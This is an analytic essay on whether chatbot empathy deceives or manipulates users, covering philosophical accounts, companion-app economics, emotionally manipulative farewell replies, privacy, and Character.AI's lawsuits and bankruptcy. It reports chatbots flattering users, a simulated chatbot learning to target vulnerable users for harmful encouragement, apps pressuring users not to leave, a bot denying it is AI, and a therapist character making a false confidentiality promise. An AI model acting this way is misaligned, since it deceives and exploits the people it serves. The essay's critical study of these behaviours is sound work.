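### What "I understand" implies

Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, ask what "I'm here for you" can mean when it comes from a chatbot. A friend who says this is promising to come round if things get worse. From a chatbot, it is true only in that the user will get a reply whenever they open the app, but they may still hear the friend's promise in it. Bhat and Long use *emotional plausibility* for the illusion that a system understands people's feelings, and *emotional truth* for the user's recognition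 that the system has no feelings. They argue that plausibility without this recognition misinforms people, even when the reply contains no factual mistakes.

In early 2025, one of the two researchers tried ten prompts, ranging from a question about the weather to "I'm feeling lonely", on each of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika. Affirming language was common across the chatbots. One person's notes on sixty conversations can show that such language is common, but not how users interpret it. Bhat and Long also object to text that appears gradually, because it looks like thinking. This example is weaker because language models do produce their replies piece by piece.

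A chatbot that says "I'm so sorry" isn't quite lying, because lying means saying something you believe is false, and it is unclear whether a language model has beliefs about its own feelings. *Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) describes other ways of misleading people that the robot ethicists Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell distinguish. People *bullshit* when they don't care whether what they say is true, *pander* when they bullshit to flatter a particular audience, and *palter* when they distract someone with an irrelevant truth.

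"I'm so sorry" resembles bullshit, because a model trained to console people would write it whether or not it was sorry. Reply D resembles pandering, because it assures the woman that she did the right thing. Reply B resembles paltering if she wanted a verdict and got comfort instead.

Whether an evasion misleads anyone depends on what people expect from the conversation. Isaac and Bridewell give the example of a friend who has written a poem and asks what you thought of it. They consider it acceptable to answer, "you must have put a lot of work into it", because friends expect some tact. That answer would be much less acceptable if the friend were about to give up a job to write poetry. Similarly, Reply B is fine if the woman only wants to get to sleep, but not if she is deciding whether to apologise.

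### Pretending to feel and hiding a purpose

On Danaher's definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal, and this serves some further purpose, either the robot's own or someone else's. He distinguishes three types, which apply to chatbots too:

- *External state deception* misleads people about the world. Reply D does this if the woman's sister has good reason to be hurt.
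- *Superficial state deception* suggests that a machine has a feeling or ability that it lacks. "I'm so sorry" seems to do this if the system feels no sorrow.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals something that the machine does have. An example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while recording them with a hidden camera.

Danaher thinks that the ordinary rules of honesty cover false claims about the world, whoever makes them. More surprisingly, he thinks that simulated feeling usually isn't deception at all:

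1. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so behaviour is the best evidence of them.
2. Facts about what a being is made of don't outweigh this evidence. Some people have much less brain tissue than usual and behave much like everyone else, and nobody doubts their feelings.
3. So if a machine behaves completely and consistently as if it cares about someone, that person is justified in treating its care as genuine.
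4. A machine's expression of care is therefore not deceptive merely because it comes from a machine.

He calls this view *ethical behaviourism*. It is a claim about what counts as good evidence of feelings, not about what feelings are.

The argument is weakest when people have another good explanation of the behaviour. If a friend cries, the most likely explanation is that she is sad, but if an actor cries on stage, we know about the script and discount the tears. We also know that a language model writes "I'm so sorry" because people have written countless condolences and developers trained the model on their writing. Its words are therefore much weaker evidence of sorrow than a friend's would be.

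Danaher could answer that the actor stops crying after the play, which is why he asks for complete and consistent behaviour. But many chatbots would fail this test. Danaher says a robot that shows affection but also acts against someone's interests may be a "false friend". A chatbot that expresses concern for the woman and then encourages her to give up on her sister fits that description. Most chatbots also never ask the next day how the phone call went. Danaher would call such affection incomplete, but he doesn't think that makes it deceptive.

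He considers hidden state deception much worse, because it can amount to betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between *thin* relations, such as between buyer and seller, and *thick* ones, such as friendship, which depend on a shared history and a sense of belonging. People in thick relations owe each other loyalty. Betrayal gives one of them good reason to reconsider what the relationship meant, and it typically involves a third party. If someone confides in a companion app for a year and then learns that the company has been using her confessions to sell advertising, she may reconsider what all those conversations meant.

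Danaher therefore recommends asking whose motives a machine's signals serve. He names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes love letters for a handsome younger man, causing Roxane to fall in love with the wrong person. In the woman's case, "That sounds really painful" may serve her or a company that wants her to come back tomorrow.

Danaher accepts the odd consequence that, on his view, a robot can betray people in this special way only if their relationship with it was genuine. But those who think the relationship was never real can still object to the hidden purpose. A con man who pretends to be a widow's friend wrongs her even though there was no friendship to betray.

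### Robot dogs and self-delusion

Robert Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, is much more critical of simulated feeling. At the time, Sony was selling a robot dog called AIBO, and promotional material described it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Some researchers hoped that such robots could keep lonely old people company. Sparrow's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

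1. Robots have no feelings, and won't have any for the foreseeable future.
2. People value a dog's companionship because the dog shares experiences with them and is fond of them.
3. So they can get this kind of comfort from a robot only by mistaking it, consciously or not, for something with feelings.
4. People have a duty to themselves, though only a weak one, to see the world accurately.
5. So they should avoid this kind of comfort, and designers who intend or foresee the mistake act wrongly.

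Sparrow mainly blames the designers. He thinks someone who dotes on a robot dog is foolish or misguided, but that "unethical" may be too strong a word for them. He doesn't object to giving an elderly relative a robot as a toy, much as one might give her a television. He thinks it is wrong to give her one hoping or expecting that she will treat it as a real pet. By the same reasoning, a company may build a chatbot that explains how the trip probably looked to the woman's sister, but it shouldn't build one to make the woman believe that somebody is worried about her.

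The third step is doubtful. Sparrow acknowledges that most owners would know their pet is a robot. He concludes that those who still say they love it as they would a real dog must subconsciously hold a false belief. No owner could disprove this. People cry over characters in films without believing, even subconsciously, that the characters exist. And some of the woman's comfort, like the comfort of writing in a diary, requires no belief about the chatbot.

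### Users who know what they are talking to

Voinea, Register and colleagues, in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), argue that people treat chatbots as fictional characters. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compares fiction to children's games of make-believe. A child playing doctor uses a cup as a stethoscope without believing it is one. A novel similarly prompts its readers to imagine things, and they can be moved by what they imagine. Voinea and colleagues think a chatbot's text works the same way, except that the user helps write the story.

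Many users describe enjoying what a chatbot says without believing it. One woman compared her relationship with a chatbot to reading romance novels, which people enjoy "even though you know it's not true". Someone who used a chatbot to imitate a dead man said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". Other users enjoy flattery while recognising it as flattery. *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* (Caddy, 2026) takes its headline from one of them. These people don't seem deluded, and it would be condescending to insist that they are.

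Chatbots are less clearly marked as fiction than novels. A novel has covers and a last page, whereas a chatbot's messages look like a friend's texts, arrive at any hour, and may refer to the user's real job and sister. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction. They think companies deliberately blur the boundary between fiction and reality for commercial reasons, and that this makes it harder for users to keep the two apart. Some companies do add reminders, such as Character.AI's notice that "everything Characters say is made up".

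*How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) uses stage magic to discuss whether the illusions that speaking machines create are deceptive. An audience that has bought tickets to see a woman sawn in half can't complain of deception when she turns out to be unharmed, but it could complain if the magician also used his tricks to sell medicine.

The chatbot's "I'm so sorry" is excusable as make-believe, because the woman can enjoy its concern as she would a fictional character's. "You did the right thing" isn't excusable in that way, because it concerns her real sister and could affect her decision about whether to phone her.

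### Véliz's objection, and what disclosure achieves

Like Misselhorn, the philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that knowing what a chatbot is doesn't stop people from reacting to it. In a 2023 column for *Nature*, *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis*, Véliz points out that people respond instinctively to faces, even crude cartoon ones. People enjoy getting a laughing emoji from a friend because the friend is amused by their joke, and a chatbot's emoji can give them much the same pleasure when nobody is amused. Véliz concludes that chatbots shouldn't use emojis or other emotive language.

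Unlike Sparrow's, this argument doesn't require a hidden false belief. If the woman believes nothing false, nobody has deceived her. But a company may still have exploited a reaction that evolved for dealing with other people, which is closer to manipulation.

However, the objection doesn't require a ban on all emotive language. "That sounds really painful" describes the woman's feelings and may well be true, but "I'm so sorry" implies that the chatbot feels sorrow, which nobody knows to be the case.

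Companies often respond to worries about deception by telling users they are talking to an AI. This corrects one possible false belief, but in the experiments described earlier, an AI label made people feel less heard and did not weaken the effect of approval on their judgement.

This makes sense, because the label shows only that an AI wrote Reply D, which may still be wrong about the woman's sister. To judge how much weight to give the chatbot's approval, she would need to know how readily it approves of people who were in the wrong, and she can't learn that from the words "AI-generated".

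More detailed disclosure has mixed results. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 22 people who had chatted for about a month with a chatbot called Day. Half of them thought Day had its own agenda. The researchers then showed the participants Day's programmed goals. All of them revised their view of Day, but they kept using phrases like "Day wanted depth". This doesn't prove that they were still confused, since people also say that a printer wants paper. But some had felt guilty after teasing Day, although they knew it was artificial, which supports Véliz's point. Bhat and Long add that explanations can backfire, citing research in which nonsensical explanations of an AI system's decisions increased people's trust.

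### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Four accounts are especially relevant to chatbots.

**Hidden exploitation.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), writing about digital technology, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the people it affects aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

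**Leading people away from ideals.** Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For example, beliefs should fit the evidence, and fear should fit the danger. The ideals that count are the influencer's own, so someone who sincerely gives terrible advice isn't manipulating anyone.

Moti Gorin (2014) argues that manipulators deliberately use a kind of influence that doesn't reliably follow the reasons people have. A salesman does this when he creates a sense of urgency whether or not the offer is about to end.

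Michael Klenk (2022) thinks that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, but don't care whether their method shows that person any reason to. They needn't hide what they are doing or say anything false.

All four accounts depend on facts about the influencer as well as the words, so we can't judge the replies just by reading them. Suppose the company behind the chatbot trains it only on users' ratings. The company knows that people like being told they were right, and it doesn't check whether they were. The woman knows she is talking to a chatbot, but not how the company trained it. The table shows whether each reply would then be manipulative.

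| Account | A: facts only | B: validation only | C: validation and facts | D: endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | No | Only if the company relies on her hearing a yes | No | Probably |
| Noggle | No | Only if the company wants her to hear a yes | No | Only if the company thinks the approval is unfounded |
| Gorin | No | Only if the chatbot would validate any reaction | No, with a reservation | Yes |
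| Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Reply A** influences the woman by telling her that her sister learned about the trip from photographs and had no chance to answer her worry. She can compare this with what she remembers, so the influence isn't hidden. It also brings her beliefs closer to the evidence, so it isn't manipulative on Noggle's account. It tracks reasons too, because the reply would have been different if her sister had been invited and refused. On Klenk's account, though, it is still manipulative, because this company would have sent something less informative if users had rated that higher.

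**Reply B** openly comforts her, and her hurt and dread fit her situation, but she may take the comfort as a yes. If the company knows that upset people tend to do this and relies on it to please them, it is exploiting a weakness she is unlikely to notice, so the reply is manipulative on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account. On Noggle's account, the reply is manipulative if the company wants her to reach a conclusion it knows the evidence doesn't support.

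For Gorin, it matters what the chatbot would have written to someone else. If it would tell people that any reaction makes sense, including a wish to humiliate a sister, its validation doesn't depend on whether the reaction is reasonable. On Klenk's account, the company's indifference is again enough to make the validation manipulative.

**Reply C** begins with comfort, which may make the woman more willing to read the rest. She might not notice this effect, but it helps her consider her sister's view rather than exploiting a weakness. Her feelings and beliefs both move closer to Noggle's ideals. The facts in the reply track reasons, as they do in Reply A. The reservation in the table is that the company would replace C with D as soon as D got better ratings, so one could argue that the company's overall method doesn't track reasons even when this reply does. The reply is objectionable on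 Klenk's account because of the company's same indifference to reasons.

**Reply D** praises her openly, but she can't easily see that the chatbot might have praised her even if she had behaved much worse. The weakness it exploits is her wish to hear that she was right. The reply is only "probably" manipulative because Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require manipulation to be intentional, and the company never decided to target her. It did knowingly use a training method that rewards replies like this one.

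On Noggle's account, the company manipulates her if it realises that one side of a quarrel can't support such a confident verdict. A friend who sent the same words and believed them would only be mistaken. On Gorin's account, the reply is manipulative because the company knows that the approval depends too little on how people behaved to track reasons. On Klenk's account, it is manipulative because the company doesn't care whether the praise helps her see any reason to think she was right.

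Every entry in Klenk's row would change with a different company. If the developers chose replies because those replies helped people see the relevant reasons, A and C would no longer be manipulative. B wouldn't be either, if the developers had also checked that users didn't mistake it for a verdict. D would be an error they hadn't managed to prevent.

Klenk's account therefore fits training on approval well, since a company can cause a lot of flattery without intending to mislead anyone in particular. But the account may be too broad. Someone who hugs a crying friend wants her to feel better and probably isn't thinking about whether the hug reveals reasons to feel better, yet it would be strange to call the hug manipulation. A defender could answer that a good friend cares about reasons even when not thinking about them, and would stop if the hug seemed to be convincing her of something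 false. The account is also little help to the woman using the chatbot, who can't tell from its words why the company trained it to write them.

### Whether a chatbot can manipulate anyone

Noggle's account, like Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's, requires an intention, and it is unclear whether chatbots have intentions. Companies do, but they may not have intended their chatbot's effect on users. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to pick out the 2% of users who would reward it for harmful encouragement. The researchers had made those users exploitable, but nobody had told the chatbot to look for them. If a real company's chatbot learned to do the same by accident, it would be odd to conclude that its users had not been manipulated just because nobody had planned it.

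One solution is to set a lower bar for what counts as an intention. Danaher sees nothing mysterious in saying that a robot has a goal, since even a simple algorithm takes steps towards some output. In this sense, the simulated chatbot pursued approval by selecting vulnerable users. That seems enough to call its behaviour manipulative but not to blame it, because blame also requires something like an ability to understand that the behaviour is wrong.

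Another approach starts from the person who ends up with the false belief. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that robots can deceive people even when nobody intends it, and that the deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. ELIZA may be an early example. Prospect's *Your chatbot doesn't love you* (2025) notes that ELIZA's users felt heard and understood, a result it describes as "perhaps unintended". This approach covers accidental deception well, but it makes deception hard to distinguish from ordinary misunderstanding. A shopper who mistakes a mannequin for a person also has a false belief, but few people would accuse the shop of deceiving him.

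What a company could have foreseen may matter more than what it intended when deciding who is responsible for harm. Voinea and colleagues use a minimal standard, under which people are responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person would have foreseen and could have taken steps to prevent. Unlike a novelist, who can't change a book after it has sold or see how each reader takes it, a chatbot company can monitor conversations and change its product within days. When Replika users complained of sexual harassment by their chatbots, for example, the company reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are responsible for foreseeable kinds of harm even though they can't predict each reply.

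OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how a company's responsibility can change within a few days. OpenAI apparently didn't intend the update to flatter users, so at launch the fair criticism was that the company should have tested for flattery. By 27 April it knew something was wrong. If OpenAI had kept the update because people liked it, it would have been flattering them knowingly, and the case for calling this manipulation would have been much stronger.

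### Whether consent removes the wrong

Suppose a woman has a job interview in the morning and asks a chatbot to tell her that she will be brilliant. She knows the praise doesn't predict how she will do, but she wants it to calm her nerves. Giving it to her doesn't seem wrong, because the influence isn't hidden and she is using the chatbot on herself, much as she might use loud music.

Reply D is different because it works only if she takes it seriously. She can't treat the chatbot's approval as evidence that she was right and also accept that it would have approved even if she had been wrong. So although she can agree to be flattered, she probably can't knowingly agree to be convinced by the flattery.

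The user in Caddy's headline recognises the sycophancy and likes how it feels, which seems to be valid consent to the pleasure. But the praise may still affect the user's judgement. Most of the students in Bo and colleagues' programming experiment never even noticed that one chatbot was sycophantic. People can't consent to an effect they don't know about, and accepting a company's terms of service doesn't change this.

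Consent also covers only the person who gives it. The woman can accept the risk of becoming too sure of herself, but she can't accept her sister's risk of never getting an apology. So her consent can excuse a pep talk much more easily than a judgment on someone else's complaint.

### Weaponized empathy

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) use "weaponized empathy" to mean replies that sound caring but serve to steer people or extract information from them. They based this warning on interviews with 20 people in their twenties. Each participant had texted Day, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in six to ten chats over one to seven weeks. A language model then used these chats to predict the participant's answers to a 57-question survey about personal values. In a two-hour interview, participants compared the predictions with their own answers and read the model's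 reasons for them.

The model's guesses fell within one point of people's answers, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. This accuracy is modest, since always guessing 3 would be within one point half the time if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale. Even so, 13 of the 20 participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, and five thought the model's chart of their values was more accurate than the one based on their own answers.

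One participant's experience shows how this trust could be misused. He had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6, but he had never mentioned the subject to Day, so the model treated his silence as indifference and predicted 2. After reading its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The fluent explanation had made him doubt his own answer. A company that wanted to change people's opinions could presumably do this on purpose.

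Yun and colleagues did not observe anyone exploiting people's trust in a chatbot. The phrase "weaponized empathy" comes from worst-case scenarios raised in the interviews, and the participants were a small group recruited through personal and professional networks. The study is better evidence that people can come to trust a chatbot's account of them than that companies exploit this trust.

Day did some of the things that worry Danaher. It kept notes on the participants, one of whom said it "seemed like a person" but had been taking notes in the background. In a message printed in the paper, Day answers a question with "I'm not AI, I'm just Day". The participants had signed up to text a chatbot and knew Day was artificial, so the denial probably fooled few of them. The same message would be much harder to defend if a companion app sent it to a lonely teenager.

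Yun and colleagues argue that chatbots' influence is more dangerous than people's. Human manipulators usually want something familiar, such as money, status or affection, and people have evolved ways to sense manipulation, but a chatbot's text gives them no facial cues to read and no motive to guess. Their argument probably overstates how well people detect deception. In experiments, people typically do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, and facial cues are also missing when a human deceives someone in writing.

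The point about accountability is more convincing. A friend who misleads the woman risks losing her friendship, while a chatbot has nothing to lose. The company behind it has a reputation to protect, but it may never learn that one user stopped speaking to her sister.

Yun and colleagues also distinguish a person's values from her welfare. A chatbot could learn that the woman values loyalty above almost everything else and use this to persuade her that her sister has been disloyal. It would understand her well and appeal to her values, but she would still be worse off.

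### Therapists who use the same techniques

Therapists also name feelings, repeat people's words back to them and validate their reactions, and they are trained and paid to do so. Late in a long day, a therapist may say "That sounds really hard" mostly out of habit. If a chatbot deceives people when it writes this, the tired therapist seems to deceive them too.

A client who thinks her therapist feels a pang of sorrow may be wrong, but she probably relies more on his commitment to notice if she gets worse, call for help in an emergency, and tell her things she doesn't want to hear. A therapist can have that commitment even when he is bored. A chatbot's expressions of concern would be less misleading if its company made and kept similar commitments, though the company, not the chatbot, would then be looking after the user.

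Therapists also use validation within limits. Linehan tells them to validate only what is valid, which rules out Reply D when they have heard only one side of a quarrel. They also owe their clients professional duties. Danaher suggests that robots, or the companies that control them, could have similar duties of loyalty, like a lawyer's to a client. These would protect users without requiring anyone to decide whether a chatbot can be a friend.

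Whether someone is manipulating a client depends on more than the techniques he uses. Suppose a therapist validates the woman's dread so that she will feel safe enough to think about her sister. He is helping her see reasons, so he isn't manipulating her on any of the four accounts. If he says the same things to keep her paying for sessions she no longer needs, and hides this from her, he is manipulating her on all of them. She can at least ask him how much longer the treatment should last, and complain to his professional body if he lies.

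## Products that use the feeling to keep people talking

The company behind a companion app has a financial interest in whether users come back, and the app talks to millions of them at once. A therapist who keeps clients paying for sessions they no longer need can do this only to the people he has time to see.

### How a companion app earns money

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) lists the usual sources of income for companion apps: subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Character.AI has given an unusually detailed account of its income because it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and its chief executive, Colin Adams, explained its finances to the court under oath. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 12 million people used the app each month and that active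 users averaged about two hours a day on it. In August 2026, subscriptions brought in $2.8 million, and advertising, which the company had introduced only in mid-2025, brought in about $2.5 million.

Two hours a day is a high average, but Adams also said that use varies widely, so a minority of very heavy users may account for much of the total time. Rijo adds that it's unclear from the declaration whether the figure dates from before or after the company stopped under-18s from chatting freely.

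Suppose the woman who left her sister out of the family trip describes the quarrel to an app like this. If she feels understood, she is more likely to open it again the next evening. Validation also encourages her to say more, which lengthens the session and gives the company more chances to show her ads. As she talks, she reveals details about her family, and if the app stores them, its replies become more personal in a way a rival app couldn't match without learning those details itself. By then she may be willing to pay for a subscription. She may also find it hard to stop, since the friendlier chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial made people sadder about parting even as their appeal wore off.

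Long conversations cost the company money too. As PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out, computing costs rise with every conversation. Before wages and other overheads, a company's monthly profit from one user is roughly

s + (a − c) × t,

where s is her subscription, t is the number of hours she talks, and a and c are what an hour of talk earns in advertising and costs in computing.

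If a user pays a flat fee and sees no advertisements, each extra hour she spends with the product costs the company money and brings in no revenue. The company earns most from her if she keeps subscribing but rarely uses the product, so extra use benefits it only if it makes her less likely to cancel.

With advertising, extra time is profitable only if it brings in more ad revenue than it adds in computing costs, and at Character.AI it probably didn't. The company was losing $8–9 million a month on estimated costs of about $13–14 million. Computing made up 45% of those costs, or roughly $6 million, while advertising brought in $2.5 million. This comparison is rough, because subscribers used some of the computing and some of it may not have gone on conversations. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself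 said its business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

Keeping people talking can attract investors even if it doesn't make a company profitable. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, though its subscriptions brought in only $0.6 million in January 2024. The investors were presumably paying for the size and devotion of its audience.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

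Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives the system time to send another message. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with both Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and a companion built for research. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye.

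To find out how companies use that moment, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish produced none. The abstract describes the sample as "1,200 real farewells", but no real users took part in this test, and the average leaves out Flourish's 200 replies. Including them would lower it to 31%.

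The test can't show why the chatbots replied like this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the behaviour into the chatbots' instructions or training produced it, and whether the designers know about it. They tested popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Users invent many of the characters on Character.AI, so a possessive reply may sometimes come from a character that a user wrote to be possessive.

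Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to some public good as well as to profit. Its result shows that a companion can let people leave, but it is weaker evidence that the business model is the reason, because Flourish also differs from the other apps in purpose and design. Advertising doesn't explain the differences between the other five either. The three that carried advertisements at the time had rates of 59%, 57% and 13.5%, and the two that didn't had rates of 31% and 26.5%.

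### Whether the tactics work, and what they cost

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of the tactics. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

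In another experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and an imaginary app's reply, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the average ratings.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies on real apps | Seconds spent after goodbye | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
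| Hinting at something to come | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going", after grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

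The sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, appeared in 3% of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The "up to 14×" increase in engagement reported in the abstract refers to the number of messages, and it is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic kept people talking about 80 seconds longer. Participants had said goodbye only because the researchers told them to, so they had less reason to leave than someone who needed to be somewhere else.

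Many participants who kept talking were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after one of the tactics, and in 75% the participant said again that they were leaving. In 43% the participant answered politely, and one reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough", but others asked, "Are you threatening me?"

The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say kept people talking by making them curious. After the other tactics, some of the extra messages came from people who were angry and told the chatbot off. Neither guilt nor the expectation of enjoying more conversation explained why people stayed.

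In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. So the most effective tactic seems to depend little on whether users feel understood. "I need you", which appeals directly to the relationship, extended conversations the least. That appeal might work much better on someone who has confided in a companion for a year, but these experiments couldn't test that.

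Neediness and restraint also made people much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more likely to say that the company deserved to be sued. The hint had none of these effects, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that kept whichever messages prolonged use without driving customers away would therefore drop the restraint and keep the hint. These effects are less certain than the extra time people spent talking, though, because people were rating a single message from an app they had never used, and the researchers didn't observe anyone quitting.

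### What people tell a chatbot that seems to understand

People who feel understood may also reveal more about themselves. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and some had told one about grief or trauma. One participant had talked about their father's death with a chatbot that drew on earlier conversations to explain why their feelings made sense. Another felt "seen and understood" when a chatbot worked out reasons for their feelings that they hadn't mentioned, and said this made them more willing to describe what had happened to them.

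Almost all the users described the chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and most thought it couldn't share their feelings or care about them. They still valued its advice and its grasp of their situation. For some, its lack of feeling made it easier to talk to, because a program couldn't embarrass them. Cao and colleagues conclude that reminding users of the difference between human and AI empathy is unlikely to protect their privacy.

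A few participants thought an empathic chatbot would keep their secrets safer. One assumed that the makers of an emotional support chatbot would make security a high priority. But users can't learn from a sympathetic reply who can read the conversation or how long the company keeps it. Most participants did nothing to protect their privacy, though a few avoided voice chats for fear of getting carried away.

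Empathy could also make people less open. A few people felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with their frustration instead of fixing the problem.

The interviews can't show that empathy caused people to reveal more, because people who share something painful will probably get a more sympathetic reply. Cao and colleagues also recruited only people who had already found a chatbot empathic.

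### Character.AI

Several families sued Character.AI, whose product is built on this kind of trust, over the deaths of teenagers who had used the app. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, writes that the suits blamed the chatbots for causing minors to kill themselves. One of them was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, links his death to a breakdown that followed a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters. The company settled several of the suits in 2026, so those cases ended without a verdict on what caused the deaths, and many of the claims about the product remain allegations.

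The Kentucky Attorney General brought a separate complaint, alleging that the app had no effective age checks or parental controls and exposed children to talk of violence, sexual assault and self-harm. The company announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats (Fortune, 2026).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive as blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company planned to sell the app, and a dispute began over whether the sale could include users' conversations.

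*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that, at the outset, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an independent ombudsman to advise the court on users' privacy, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one.

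On 23 November, 42 attorneys general filed an objection to the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says that the chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed suicidal thoughts or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists or doctors. The attorneys general argued that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete chats when users asked, and could resell the data.

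An earlier filing by the states shows how a chatbot can encourage people to confide. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) says that consumer groups had tested a character that posed as a therapist and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". The character could not keep that promise because the company held the chats.

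Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. The judge had earlier made Character.AI reveal who was behind the buyer, and Harrison Dupré names the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the buyer will run the app, chats will transfer so that people can keep using their accounts, and no under-18 accounts or data will be included. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

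Excluding minors' accounts addresses part of the states' objection, but it doesn't help adults who believed the therapist character's promise or children whose accounts list a false age.

### What exactly is objectionable

Critics of companion apps may object that companies exploit lonely people, that they hide a conflict of interest behind expressions of care, or that they take time people wouldn't want to give.

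**Exploiting loneliness.** To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of their weak position, and this can be wrong even when they gain from it. A driver who charges a stranded walker $500 for a lift exploits her, even though she is better off than if he had driven past. So companies can't answer the charge of exploitation just by showing that their apps relieve loneliness for an evening. But selling a lonely widower some company at a fair price isn't exploitation, any more than selling food to the hungry is. Telling him "I need you" as he tries to leave does seem unfair, because it may work on him precisely when few other people need him. This is plausible, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test whether lonely people stay longer.

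**A hidden conflict of interest.** When someone sounds caring, we tend to assume that their suggestions are for our benefit. At eleven at night, the woman might be better off going to bed or messaging her sister, but a company that earns more from longer sessions would prefer her to keep talking. People can often allow for common conflicts like this. For example, clients can treat a financial adviser's advice with more caution if he discloses that he earns a commission. A chatbot's sympathy doesn't prompt that caution, and it led a few of Cao and colleagues' participants to trust the company more.

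**Time users would regret spending.** Keeping people talking is objectionable when they would look back and wish they had stopped sooner. Some people who spend two hours inventing a story with a favourite character may consider it the best part of their day, and nobody has wronged them by making the app enjoyable. Many of De Freitas and colleagues' participants stayed while repeating that they had to go, which suggests that they hadn't wanted the extra conversation. But the researchers didn't ask whether it had been worth it, and people who stay at a party after saying goodbye are often glad they did.

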